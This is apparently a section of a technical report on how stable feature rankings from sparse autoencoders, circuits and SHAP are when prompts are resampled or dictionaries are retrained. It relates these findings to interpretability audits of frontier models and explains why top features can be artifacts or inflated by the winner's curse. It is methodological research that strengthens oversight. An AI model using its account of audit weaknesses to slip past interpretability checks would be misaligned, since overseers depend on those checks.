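Suppose the features in places 1–10 swap with those in places 11–20, so that the top ten is entirely new. Twenty features have each moved ten places, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2000$. With 250 features, the rank correlation $\rho$ is still 0.999, and with a million it differs from 1 only in the fourteenth decimal place. Conversely, thousands of features with scores near zero can change places and lower $\rho$ while the top ten stays the same. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* has a mild example of the first case. Overall rankings changed little in its bootstrap, but for the part of the model that produces the robot's movements, the new top three typically contained only two of the original three.

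### Interpretability ratings

The most detailed study of overlap between top lists is by van der Ben and colleagues, who ranked features by the four interpretability ratings: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used dictionaries for the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 randomly chosen active features in each experiment. To test the effect of chance, they collected the 100 texts that most activated a feature, drew ten of them, and had a language model explain and rate the feature. They did this five times for each of 239 features in Pythia and 159 in Apertus. In another experiment, they kept the texts the same and reworded only the explanation, three times per feature.

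The table converts their lifts back into the approximate number of features that two top tens shared.

| Rating | New texts, Pythia | New texts, Apertus | New wording, Pythia | New wording, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.3 | 0.6 | 7 | 9 |
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Purity | 0.7 | 1.3 | 9 | 8 |
| Fuzzing | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3 | 4 |
| Expected by chance | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

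With new texts, the top-ten lists for simulation, detection and purity overlapped with the original lists about as much as random lists would, and the top-twenty lists did little better. Fuzzing's overlap was above chance, but fuzzing was also the only rating for which rewording alone replaced most of the list. Someone who used any of these ratings to pick the ten most interpretable features would mostly be picking at random.

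The explanations hardly changed between draws. For one Pythia feature, all five described algebraic equations and variable assignments in almost the same words, yet the simulation rating ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the texts used for scoring. An auditor therefore can't check a rating's reliability by seeing whether the explanations agree.

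The five draws don't look independent. Their average simulation ratings were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. Averages over hundreds of separately drawn features shouldn't vary this much, and certainly not in the same pattern for two different models. Perhaps each draw took the same positions from every feature's list of 100 texts. A shift that affects all features equally wouldn't change their order, so it doesn't explain the poor overlap, but it does mean the draws aren't simple random samples.

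Detection ratings also seem to come in steps of 0.05, at least in all the published examples. With so few possible values, many features must tie for places in the top ten, and which ones make the list depends on how the software breaks ties. This may be why detection did badly here but well on another measure. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the model that wrote the explanations, stable differences between features accounted for 85% of the variance in Apertus's detection ratings, but the two top tens shared only about two features.

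These results are only indirect evidence about audits that rank features by activation or attribution. The ratings measure how well a description fits a feature, and each used about ten texts, while OpenAI's two attribution lists averaged over 35 and 148 pairs of answers. The features were also a random sample, and most of them probably had similar ratings. The top ten out of a million features may score far above the rest, in which case the same amount of noise would change the ranking less. The results apply more directly to auditors who use such ratings to decide which labels to trust.

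### Circuits found by attribution

Méloux and colleagues studied circuit discovery, which is closer to an attribution ranking. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components that together carry out a task. To find one, researchers use gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes, average the estimates over a dataset, and keep a connected set of high-scoring connections. The main difference from a top-k list is that the number of connections can vary.

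They redrew the dataset 100 times and found a new circuit each time. The tasks were to name the person who receives something in a short story, to choose a verb that agrees with a noun, and to give a year later than the one in the prompt. The average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.56, which for circuits of equal size means that they shared about 72% of their connections. The results differed a lot by model:

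| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient in a story | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in larger models. The table fits this conclusion, since Llama 3.2 1B has roughly ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but two families of models are not enough to establish a trend. Circuit size may also matter. With the usual settings, the circuit for the story task in the Instruct model had only about seven connections, and replacing one of seven lowers the Jaccard index to 0.75. If such a trend continued up to frontier models, circuits would be weaker evidence in audits, but nobody has tested whether it does.

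Surprisingly, circuits were more stable on entirely new datasets (0.79) and on reworded prompts (0.80) than under the bootstrap. The overall averages understate the gap between the bootstrap and rewording, because the rewording test left out the verb task, on which the bootstrap circuits were the most stable. On the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for rewording. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. But the circuits also differed in quality. For Llama 3.2 1B on the story task, the circuit's output disagreed with the model's 66% of the time under the bootstrap and 15% of the time with new datasets. Resampling noise alone is unlikely to cause such a difference, so the tests probably differed in some other way too, and the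 bootstrap's 0.56 may underestimate how stable circuits would be on fresh prompts.

Changing the pipeline could alter the selection more than changing the data. On the later-year task, the researchers changed both how they averaged scores over prompts and what they replaced a component's activation with. The Instruct model's circuit went from 28 connections to ten, with only three in common. The two circuits disagreed with the full model 19% and 20% of the time, so testing whether the selected parts reproduce the behaviour wouldn't have revealed that another reasonable pipeline selects mostly different parts.

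Some connections still recurred often. For GPT-2 small on the same task, Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the pipeline together and collected 330 circuits. The most frequent connection appeared in 92% of them, the tenth in 62% and the fiftieth in 49%. From a single circuit, readers couldn't have told the most frequent connection from the fiftieth. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, as a minimum, to be called stable. Two top-ten lists would need to share at least nine features to exceed 0.8.

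### Rankings of SAE features by activation

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) directly bootstraps an activation-based ranking of SAE features in the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, with much more encouraging results. The researchers redrew three pools of prompts 500 times at one layer and 300 times at three others. At every layer, the twelve features they reported stayed in the top 50 every time. One feature that originally ranked first ranked first or second in at least 95% of the repetitions.

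It is much easier for the top twelve features to stay in the top 50 than to stay in the top twelve. The differences between the pools were also very large. At two of the layers, eleven of the top 50 features had an average activity of at least 5 on one pool and below 0.5 on another. Such features can be expected to stay near the top, but the changes between two snapshots of the same model may be much subtler. Still, the top twelve were just as stable at the earliest of the four layers, where no feature met both thresholds. Rankings can clearly be stable under new prompts, and an auditor shouldn't assume that a list is worthless because nobody has resampled it.

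### SHAP rankings

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in models that use tables of data to predict outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default. Here, "feature" means an input variable like income. SHAP, the most common score, estimates how much a variable contributes to a prediction, on average over all combinations of the other variables. To see what happens without a variable, SHAP fills in values from a random sample of other people's data, so a different sample can change the ranking even if the model and the borrower stay the same.

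Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times per prediction, each time with a different sample of 100 rows. For one neural network, the top three variables changed by more than a randomised baseline in 24–49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. But the overall distance between the sets of scores almost never exceeded its own baseline. Small changes in the scores were enough to reorder nearly tied variables.

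Many changes of this kind are harmless swaps between third and fourth place. On two of the datasets, about German borrowers and diabetes patients, the leading variable kept first place in 96–97% of runs, but on a larger credit dataset it did so in only 70%, or 80% with a better sampling method. How stable first place is depends on how far ahead the leader is. The larger credit dataset has just ten variables, so even two top threes picked at random would share 0.9 variables on average.

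Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random sample with a few cluster centres that summarise the data. The runs then agreed much better with each other, but on the large credit dataset 78–90% of the comparisons with a full-data ranking exceeded the baseline for the top three. A pipeline can produce consistent results because it repeats the same error. Resampling prompts can't reveal such an error, so an auditor also needs to vary the pipeline.

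Repeated runs can improve a ranking as well as test it. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, simulated data with 1,000 variables, of which only ten had any relation to the outcome. A single SHAP run put four of the ten in the first ten places and gave the strongest one a score of zero. The researchers then redrew the data, trained a new model and recomputed the scores 1,000 times. They ranked the variables by

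$$(1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s},$$

where $P_0$ is the share of runs in which a variable's score is zero, $m$ is its median score in the other runs, and $s$ is the standard deviation over all runs. This put seven real variables in the first ten places and an eighth in twelfth. Just ten runs put eight in the first ten. The study is less relevant to auditing a single model, because each run involved a new model, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from the formula and how much from the averaging.

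### Is a stable ranking impossible?

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that some of this instability is unavoidable. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of variable $j$ in a trained model $f$. They want a ranking to have three properties:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
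- It is complete if it puts one of any two variables above the other, with no ties.

Their theorem assumes that the variables come in correlated groups, and that for any two variables $j$ and $k$ in a group, there is one trained model in which $j$ is more important and another in which $k$ is. They call this second assumption the Rashomon property. Suppose a ranking were faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must rank one of the two variables higher, say $j$. Because it is stable, it must do so for every model, including the one in which $k$ is more important. The ranking is then not faithful to that model, which is a contradiction. The proof is correct, and Caraker and colleagues have also verified it in the proof checker Lean.

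The theorem is about retrained models, however, and a safety audit before a release usually concerns one. Caraker and colleagues themselves list a procedure that yields a single model among the ways to escape it. New prompts don't change what the auditor is trying to estimate, which is each feature's average score in this model over all relevant prompts. Unless two features are exactly tied, enough prompts will put them in the right order. Their formula for how many models one needs to separate two variables works equally well for prompts:

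$$n \approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference between two features' scores, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference from prompt to prompt, and 2.71 is the value for a 5% chance of getting the order wrong. Suppose two features have true scores of 0.30 and 0.28, and their values vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. Then $\sigma^2 = 0.32$ and $\Delta = 0.02$, so the auditor needs about 2,200 prompts, which is possible but may be impractical.

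The theorem requires more than correlation, although the paper's summary says that no ranking can have all three properties "when features are collinear". In Caraker and colleagues' set of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, three pairs of variables had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but none changed order when the researchers retrained the model, because one variable in each pair was much more important. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 71 had at least one pair with a correlation above 0.5, and in 52 the order of such a pair flipped in more than 10% of retrained models. So the problem is common, but it requires variables that are both correlated and about equally important.

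The definition of stability is also very strict, since just one model among thousands with a different ranking violates it. An auditor would be happy with a ranking that holds in 99% of cases.

For language models, Caraker and colleagues have experimental evidence but no proof. They fine-tuned the small model DistilBERT five times and ranked the words in ten sentences by how much attention each word received. Of the pairs of neighbouring words, 14.5% changed order in more than a tenth of the models. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right because attention to words is quite different from the activity of SAE features.

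The theorem does matter for general claims about what harmful fine-tuning does, because these cover many possible models. If a dictionary has two features for nearly the same concept, one fine-tuned model may rely more on the first and another on the second, and no strict order would be right for both. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over about 25 models and reporting a tie where the difference is too small. An auditor could do the same with near-duplicate features and report that both are near the top without ranking one above the other.

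### The missing measurement

None of these studies resampled a ranking from a safety audit of a frontier model. Neither Anthropic's top-ten lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor OpenAI's two top-100 lists came with inclusion rates, and readers can't compute them without the scores for each prompt. We also don't know how the sources of variation combine. The studies above mostly change one thing at a time, but an audit may use new prompts, sample new answers, and have another language model write the labels and filter out the uninteresting features.

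The companies could fill much of this gap with little extra work. The honeypot list for Sonnet 4.5 would be the easiest to start with, because Anthropic measured its features on the prompts alone. If the researchers saved each feature's average activity on each prompt for both snapshots, they could calculate how often "Fake or suspicious content" stays in first place, and they wouldn't need to run either snapshot again.

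## Does a top feature return when the dictionary is retrained?

If Anthropic redrew the prompts repeatedly and "Fake or suspicious content" came first every time, the feature could still be an accident of one training run, because every ranking would use the same dictionary.

Whether a feature returns after retraining matters more for some claims than for others. A feature is a direction, and if the model's activations along that direction rose between two snapshots, that remains true however the dictionary was trained. But the claim that no other feature rose as much depends on which other features are in the dictionary, and training with another seed would have produced a partly different set. Retraining can also weaken the claim that the model itself uses a feature, because a direction that appears in only one dictionary out of ten may reflect just one of many equally good ways to divide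 up the activations.

### Matching features across seeds

The test has four steps:

1. Train a few more dictionaries on the same activations with the same settings, and change only the seed.
2. For each feature on the original top-k list, find the most similar direction in each new dictionary. The usual measure is the cosine, and a common rule counts a feature as matched if
$$\max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j) \ge 0.7.$$
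3. Do the same for every feature in the original dictionary, and compare the two matching rates.
4. Rank the new dictionary's features too, and check whether the matches are near the top there.

The third step provides a baseline. If 60% of the top 50 features return, they are more stable than the dictionary as a whole when its return rate is 30%, and less stable when it is 90%. Researchers often leave out the fourth step, checking rank, even though a direction can return and rank 5,000th.

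Hardly any matches at the 0.7 threshold are coincidences, because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, like that of GPT-2 small, typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. But matched features can still differ considerably. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

Training the dictionaries takes far more compute than matching features between them, since comparing 50 features with a million takes only 50 million cosines. One new dictionary is enough for a fair estimate of the matching rate across the whole top 50, but not for a good estimate of any one feature's chance of reappearing. Even if a feature has a match in each of four new dictionaries, that chance could be as low as 47%, because a feature with a 47% chance would match in all four about 5% of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$).

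The dictionaries being compared also need different starting points. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report that the archetypal SAE, a supposedly stable type of dictionary, owed its stability to a shared initialisation. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Agreement between those dictionaries may therefore overstate how well independent ones would agree.

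### How much of a dictionary returns

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule than the one above when they found that only 30% of features recurred in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, once by the directions $d_i$ that rebuild the activation and once by the vectors $w_i$ that determine when a feature is active. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. In a 32,000-feature dictionary for Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared. When they trained nine dictionaries with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

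The share of features that differ depends heavily on the matching rule. EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose ran these experiments, also tried dropping the cosine threshold and requiring only that the two pairings agree. More than 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary still differed, far fewer than the 70% that differed with the threshold. Larger dictionaries overlapped less under either rule. This is a bad sign for audits that use dictionaries with millions of features, although these experiments did not include one that large.

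A feature can have an accurate label even if it has no counterpart in a retrained dictionary. One of Paulo and Belrose's features had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and a language model given this label predicted with 87% accuracy which texts activated the feature. The feature's cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features returned, but many of their labels still scored well.

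Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that features will return either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small datasets with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but only 2% of its features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. More data helps up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on as many as 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never return levelled off at about 8%.

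### Are the most important features the stable ones?

Auditors care about the top-ranked features, and an average over the whole dictionary could overstate or understate how often those features return after retraining. Two papers from 2026 seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether they do.

In June, Gerasimov and colleagues reported on 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About half of the features were stable, returning in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, returning in at most 5%. Many of the unstable features concerned spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". The researchers removed random features from each group and measured how much worse the reconstruction and the model's predictions became. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the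 stable features still did far more damage. If this pattern held at the top of a ranking, a high score would be a sign that a feature returns.

Delisle and Tan (2026) found that top-ranked features can be less likely to return than random ones. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained several dictionaries for each of ten models and ranked the features by ablation effect. In GPT-2, about 3 of the 50 features with the largest effects had a match in another training run, compared with about 23 of 50 random features. Four other models showed much the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of features that had a match.

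| Model | Variance along one direction | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 300 | Top 50 after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 62% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 39.5% | 73% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 69% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 81% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 92% | 84% | 94.5% |

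### How one direction fills the top of a ranking

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations. On a few tokens, often the first one in a text, a handful of the model's activation coordinates take enormous values. These tokens act as "attention sinks", which can receive surplus attention from the model's attention heads.

These values are so large that, in the strongly affected models, at least 93% of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component $v$. Dictionary training minimises squared error, and reconstructing the component along $v$ reduces that error more than reconstructing anything else.

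There are many ways to rebuild it. The dictionaries in question are of the TopK type, which puts no limit on how strongly a feature is active. One feature that points along $v$ would be enough. But a pair of features that each point only partly along $v$ works just as well:

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u.$$

Here $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. If each feature has an activity of $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the two parts along $u$ cancel and exactly $a\,v$ remains. This works for any $u$ and any angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions, all equally good under the training objective. If two seeds both end up with $\theta = 60°$ but with perpendicular choices of $u$, their features have a cosine of only 0.25 and fail the matching test, although both pairs reconstruct $a\,v$ exactly.

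In real dictionaries, more features share the job. Delisle and Tan call these features tiles and count 38 to 106 per model, about 1% of all features. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles returned in another training run.

The cancellation also explains why tiles score so highly. If both features in the example are removed, the squared error is $a^2$, which is what losing the component along $v$ should cost. If only one is removed, the error is

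$$\frac{a^2}{4\cos^2\theta}.$$

At 60 degrees this is again $a^2$, so removing one feature causes as much error as removing both. At 80 degrees it is $8.3a^2$, and nearly all of the error lies along $u$, where the original activation had no component. The large ablation effect comes from breaking a cancellation inside the dictionary, so it isn't evidence that the model relies on a concept the tile represents.

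Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top-50 feature that is perpendicular to $v$. In four of the affected models, this alone caused 88–100% of the damage. They also tested the suspected cause by adding a penalty on total activity in GPT-2. The penalty should discourage partly aligned features, because they need a larger total activity, $a/\cos\theta$ instead of $a$. It raised the top-50 matching rate from 6% to 95%. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because reconstruction and sparsity changed by less than 1%.

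ReLU dictionaries have such a penalty built in, and their top 50 features matched at rates of 95–100% in every model. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were ReLU dictionaries, so they probably did not have this problem. However, in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, a ReLU dictionary explained less of the variance (83%) than a TopK dictionary of similar sparsity (89%).

### The Gemma models and the repair

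In the two Gemma models, the top 50 features returned more often than the rest of the dictionary, so the reversal doesn't appear. The dominant direction holds less of the variance in these models, which fits the explanation, but two models from one family aren't enough to locate the threshold.

The exception also depends on how features are scored. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by a gradient-based attribution instead of ablation, the top-50 matching rate fell from 87% to 45.5% for Gemma-2-2B and from 92% to 16% for Gemma-2-9B. OpenAI's two top-100 lists used attribution, so Gemma's good ablation results are weak evidence that the features on those lists would return. But those lists used differences between paired answers, which may remove much of what massive activations contribute. Delisle and Tan didn't test such differences, or activation differences between two snapshots.

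They fix this by subtracting the component along $v$ before training the dictionary and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models with the reversal, this raised top-50 matching from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. An auditor who already has a dictionary can avoid retraining it by leaving out every feature whose squared cosine with $v$ is at least 0.01. This removed only 0.7–3.9% of the features and brought the matching rate to 77.5–96%. In GPT-2, ignoring the first token when computing the scores worked nearly as well, but this wouldn't help with Qwen-2.5-7B, whose dominant direction still holds 99.7% of the variance when first tokens are left out.

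The filtered lists are more useful as well as more stable. Delisle and Tan picked five features from each list and tried to use them to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. With the original lists, this never worked in any of the three models tested. With the filtered lists, the success rates were higher but still low, at 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

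We don't know how far these numbers apply to an audit. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries of at most 33,000 features on five million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found that features match poorly at that budget anyway. Companies also often rescale activations or drop extreme ones before training. For publicly released dictionaries, Delisle and Tan measured only how much the dominant direction inflates the reconstruction score. The effect was nearly a hundredfold in Qwen Scope, but it almost vanished when they left out extreme activations, and it was very small in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. These results don't justify assuming that 47 of the top 50 features in a company's audit are artifacts. But computing $v$ and its share of the variance takes very little work, and an auditor who finds a share above 90% has good reason to filter the list.

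### How far the two papers agree

The two papers differ mainly in which features the researchers examined. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random members of the stable and unstable groups, while Delisle and Tan looked at the 50 highest-scoring features. If about 1% of features have huge scores and never return, they barely affect an average over thousands of features but can make up most of a top-50 list. The models and settings don't explain the conflict, since both papers include GPT-2, TopK dictionaries with 64 active features, neighbouring layers and a threshold of 0.7.

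Delisle and Tan's other results support this reading. Across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model. In the affected models, the top 300 features returned more often than the dictionary as a whole. So more important features tend to be more stable, except among roughly the top hundred, which are the ones auditors read.

Gerasimov and colleagues saw only a modest change even when they removed many unstable features, which is hard to reconcile with Delisle and Tan's results. Delisle and Tan found about 65 tiles in GPT-2 whether they halved or doubled the size of the dictionary. If Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries had as many, about one in 25 of their unstable features was a tile, and removing 400 unstable features would have removed about 16 tiles. The damage should have been obvious, because removing a single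 top-50 feature from Delisle and Tan's dictionaries raised the loss by about 0.1 on average. Perhaps Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries had fewer tiles because they were trained on a billion tokens, 200 times as many as Delisle and Tan's. Counting the tiles in those dictionaries would show whether they had fewer.

### Reporting groups of features

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features together span a subspace that returns when the dictionary is retrained. In their view, much of the instability comes from different sets of features describing the same subspace, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

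They first showed that it can happen. They made artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane, and trained dictionaries on them. The other 80 returned almost every time, while those in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time. For GPT-2 they took the main directions spanned by the unstable features in one dictionary and measured how much of another dictionary's unstable features these directions capture:

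$$\frac{\|P_A X_B\|^2}{\|X_B\|^2}.$$

The columns of $X_B$ are the unstable features of dictionary B, and $P_A$ projects onto the main directions from dictionary A. The main directions from a dictionary trained with a different seed captured nearly as much of these features as the dictionary's own main directions did.

This result is less impressive because the subspace is large. The unstable features effectively fill 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of any direction. Delisle and Tan made a similar comparison for features unusually aligned with $v$ and included a random baseline. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, the subspaces from two seeds scored 0.36 in Qwen-2.5-7B, against 0.04 for random subspaces, and 0.68 in GPT-2, against 0.59. The groups return in part, but in GPT-2 the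 agreement is only slightly better than chance.

Groups are still the better unit for an ablation. In the two-feature example, removing both features removes exactly $a\,v$, whatever $u$ and $\theta$ the seed produced. Qwen-2.5-7B behaves similarly. When Delisle and Tan removed its top 50 features one at a time, over 90% of the total damage came from the parts perpendicular to $v$. When they removed a group of 141 aligned features together, the loss rose by 7.7, and removing only the group's component along $v$ raised it by 6.1.

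An auditor can do something similar on a smaller scale. If three features near the top of the ranking have similar directions, or tend to cancel each other, it makes sense to report them as one entry and check whether their span returns in another dictionary. Geneticists also group correlated neighbouring variants. But a group is harder to name, and readers can't form an opinion about a subspace spanned by 141 features as easily as they can about one feature labelled "deception".

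### Does a matching feature do the same thing?

Even a feature that returns may behave differently in its new dictionary, because two features can add the same direction but be active on different tokens. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li removed a feature, separately removed its partner from another seed's dictionary, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the first change's squared size. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12–70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners. The percentages include pairs with low cosines, because Li gave every feature a partner, however poor the match.

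Li also gives a formula that shows what a cosine of 0.7 is worth. At the layer where the features act, the relative error of a pair is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the features' activities across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the overall sizes of those activities. The best possible $r$ gives an error of $1 - c^2\rho^2$. With $c = 0.7$ this is at least 0.51, even if the two features are active on exactly the same tokens. Getting the error down to 0.25 requires a cosine of at least 0.87. This cheaper calculation predicted the outcome of the full test wrongly for at most 1.3% of pairs in Li's first set of test images. The usual threshold is therefore reasonable for finding related features but too low for treating two features as interchangeable. Language models may differ, but the formula holds for them too.

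### When the dictionary picks the token

A feature's ablation score can also change because researchers measured it on a different token. A feature is active on many tokens, and researchers commonly remove it only where it is most active. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (August 2026), Noël pointed out that this token depends on the dictionary, so two dictionaries are scored on different tokens.

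To separate the two effects, Noël trained six dictionaries from the same starting point, so that feature 500, for example, began as the same direction in all six. They differed in one choice each, such as the learning rate or the order of the texts. Any two dictionaries gave the same token for only 13.9% of features on Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% on Gemma-3-1B. Choosing at random among the tokens where a feature is active would have given 3.5% on Gemma-2-2B. Noël also matched features between dictionaries in Gemma Scope, and each pair of dictionaries gave the same token for 30–48% of the matched features.

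Noël then split the variance of the ablation scores by source. On Gemma-2-2B, disagreement between dictionaries about particular features accounted for 7.6% of the variance when tokens were chosen separately for each dictionary. When Noël measured all six dictionaries at the same tokens, this fell to 0.0%, too small to detect. On Gemma-3-1B it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another reasonable way of choosing the shared tokens. A much larger share, 67.4%, came from differences between tokens for the same feature in the same dictionary. Using more text made the agreement worse because there were more tokens to choose from.

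The experiment covers only Gemma models, small dictionaries, and features active at the same token in all six dictionaries. Dictionaries with different seeds would presumably disagree more. The choice of token cannot explain Delisle and Tan's results, because they averaged the damage over all tokens.

An auditor can easily fix this by taking the tokens from the texts, either as a list fixed in advance or as an average over whole prompts, and using the same tokens for every dictionary. Noël also recommends dividing each effect by the size of the vector removed, because frequently active features tend to have larger activations. In a comparison of rare features from a trained dictionary with similar features from a partly random one, the trained features had smaller effects before this correction and larger effects after it.

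## How picking the top features inflates their effects, and how to correct for it

A top feature usually scores lower when it is measured again with new prompts or in a new dictionary, because the score that put it on the list was partly luck. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The bias matters most for claims about how large a feature's effect is. An auditor who knows the standard error of every score can correct much of it.

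### Why the top scores are too high

An observed score $x_i$ is the sum of the feature's true effect $\theta_i$ and some noise:

$$x_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

For a feature chosen in advance, the noise is zero on average. But sorting by $x_i$ picks out features with a large sum, and a sum tends to be large when both of its parts are. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the bias from Jensen's inequality, which applies because the maximum is a convex function:

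$$E\left[\max_i x_i\right] \ge \max_i \theta_i.$$

On average, the top score is at least as high as the largest true effect of any feature, and the top-ranked feature may not be the one with that effect.

The size of the bias depends on how much luck a feature needed. Suppose a feature makes the list if its score exceeds a cut-off $c$, and let $\mu = \theta/\mathrm{SE}$ be its true effect in standard errors. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011), in *Bayesian Methods to Overcome the Winner’s Curse in Genetic Studies*, show that when the feature makes the list, its score is too high by an average of

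$$\frac{\phi(c-\mu)}{1-\Phi(c-\mu)}$$

standard errors, where $\phi$ is the density of the normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. The denominator is the feature's chance of making the list, known as the power. With a cut-off of 5, a feature with a true effect of 4 gets onto the list in 16% of attempts and then scores 5.5 on average, which is 38% too high. A feature with a true effect of 7 makes the list 98% of the time, and its average score there is less than 1% too high.

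Xu and colleagues quote a review by Ioannidis, Thomas and Daly (2009) that puts the typical inflation at about 60% when the power is 10%. At that power, the formula gives 60% for a cut-off of about 4.2 standard errors, but only 42% for the usual GWAS threshold of 5.45. For a top-k list, the score of the feature just below the list acts much like a cut-off, though it isn't fixed.

### When no feature has any effect

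In the extreme case, every true effect in the ranking is zero. If the $N$ scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected number above $t$ standard errors is $N(1-\Phi(t))$. For two million features, this equals one at $t = 4.9$. The largest score would average slightly more, about 5.0, and the tenth largest would be about 4.4.

The standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$, so the top score would be about $0.84s$ with 35 pairs of answers and $0.41s$ with 148, the numbers of pairs in OpenAI's two case studies. A feature chosen beforehand would reach 5.0 standard errors by chance only once in 3.5 million attempts, so the top feature would look highly significant if we ignored that it was picked from 2 million. Using a smaller dictionary lowers the top score much less than using more prompts, since the largest of 20,000 scores is still about 4.0 standard errors above zero.

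Ordinary confidence intervals fail for the same reason. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reports a simulation that computed the usual 90% interval for the candidate with the highest score. The interval contained that candidate's true value in only 0.85% of datasets when there was no signal, 78% when the signal was medium and 89% when it was strong. With a strong signal, the same candidate had the highest score nearly every time, so chance had little effect on which one was selected.

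### Correlation, sparse activity and heavy tails

Real scores are neither independent nor normally distributed. Correlation usually makes the bias smaller. If two million features behaved like 20,000 independent ones because many were near-duplicates, the highest score expected among features with no real effect would fall from 5.0 to 4.0 standard errors. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, because some prompts raise all features at once, it would fall from 5.0 to about 3.5. But chance errors also tend to push the scores of correlated features in the same direction, so five related features at the top of a list may all be too high together, and their agreement is weak evidence that the effect is real.

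Sparse activity has the opposite effect. Suppose a feature has an activity of 10 on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest. Its true average is 0.01, and the standard error with 35 prompts is 0.053. In 3.4% of samples, at least one prompt activates the feature, which raises its average to 0.29 or more, over five standard errors above the truth. Normally distributed noise would produce an error this large in about one sample in eight million. If 100,000 features in the dictionary behaved like this one, about 3,400 would have scores more than five standard errors too high. Heavy-tailed scores, where a few prompts have extreme values, cause the same problem.

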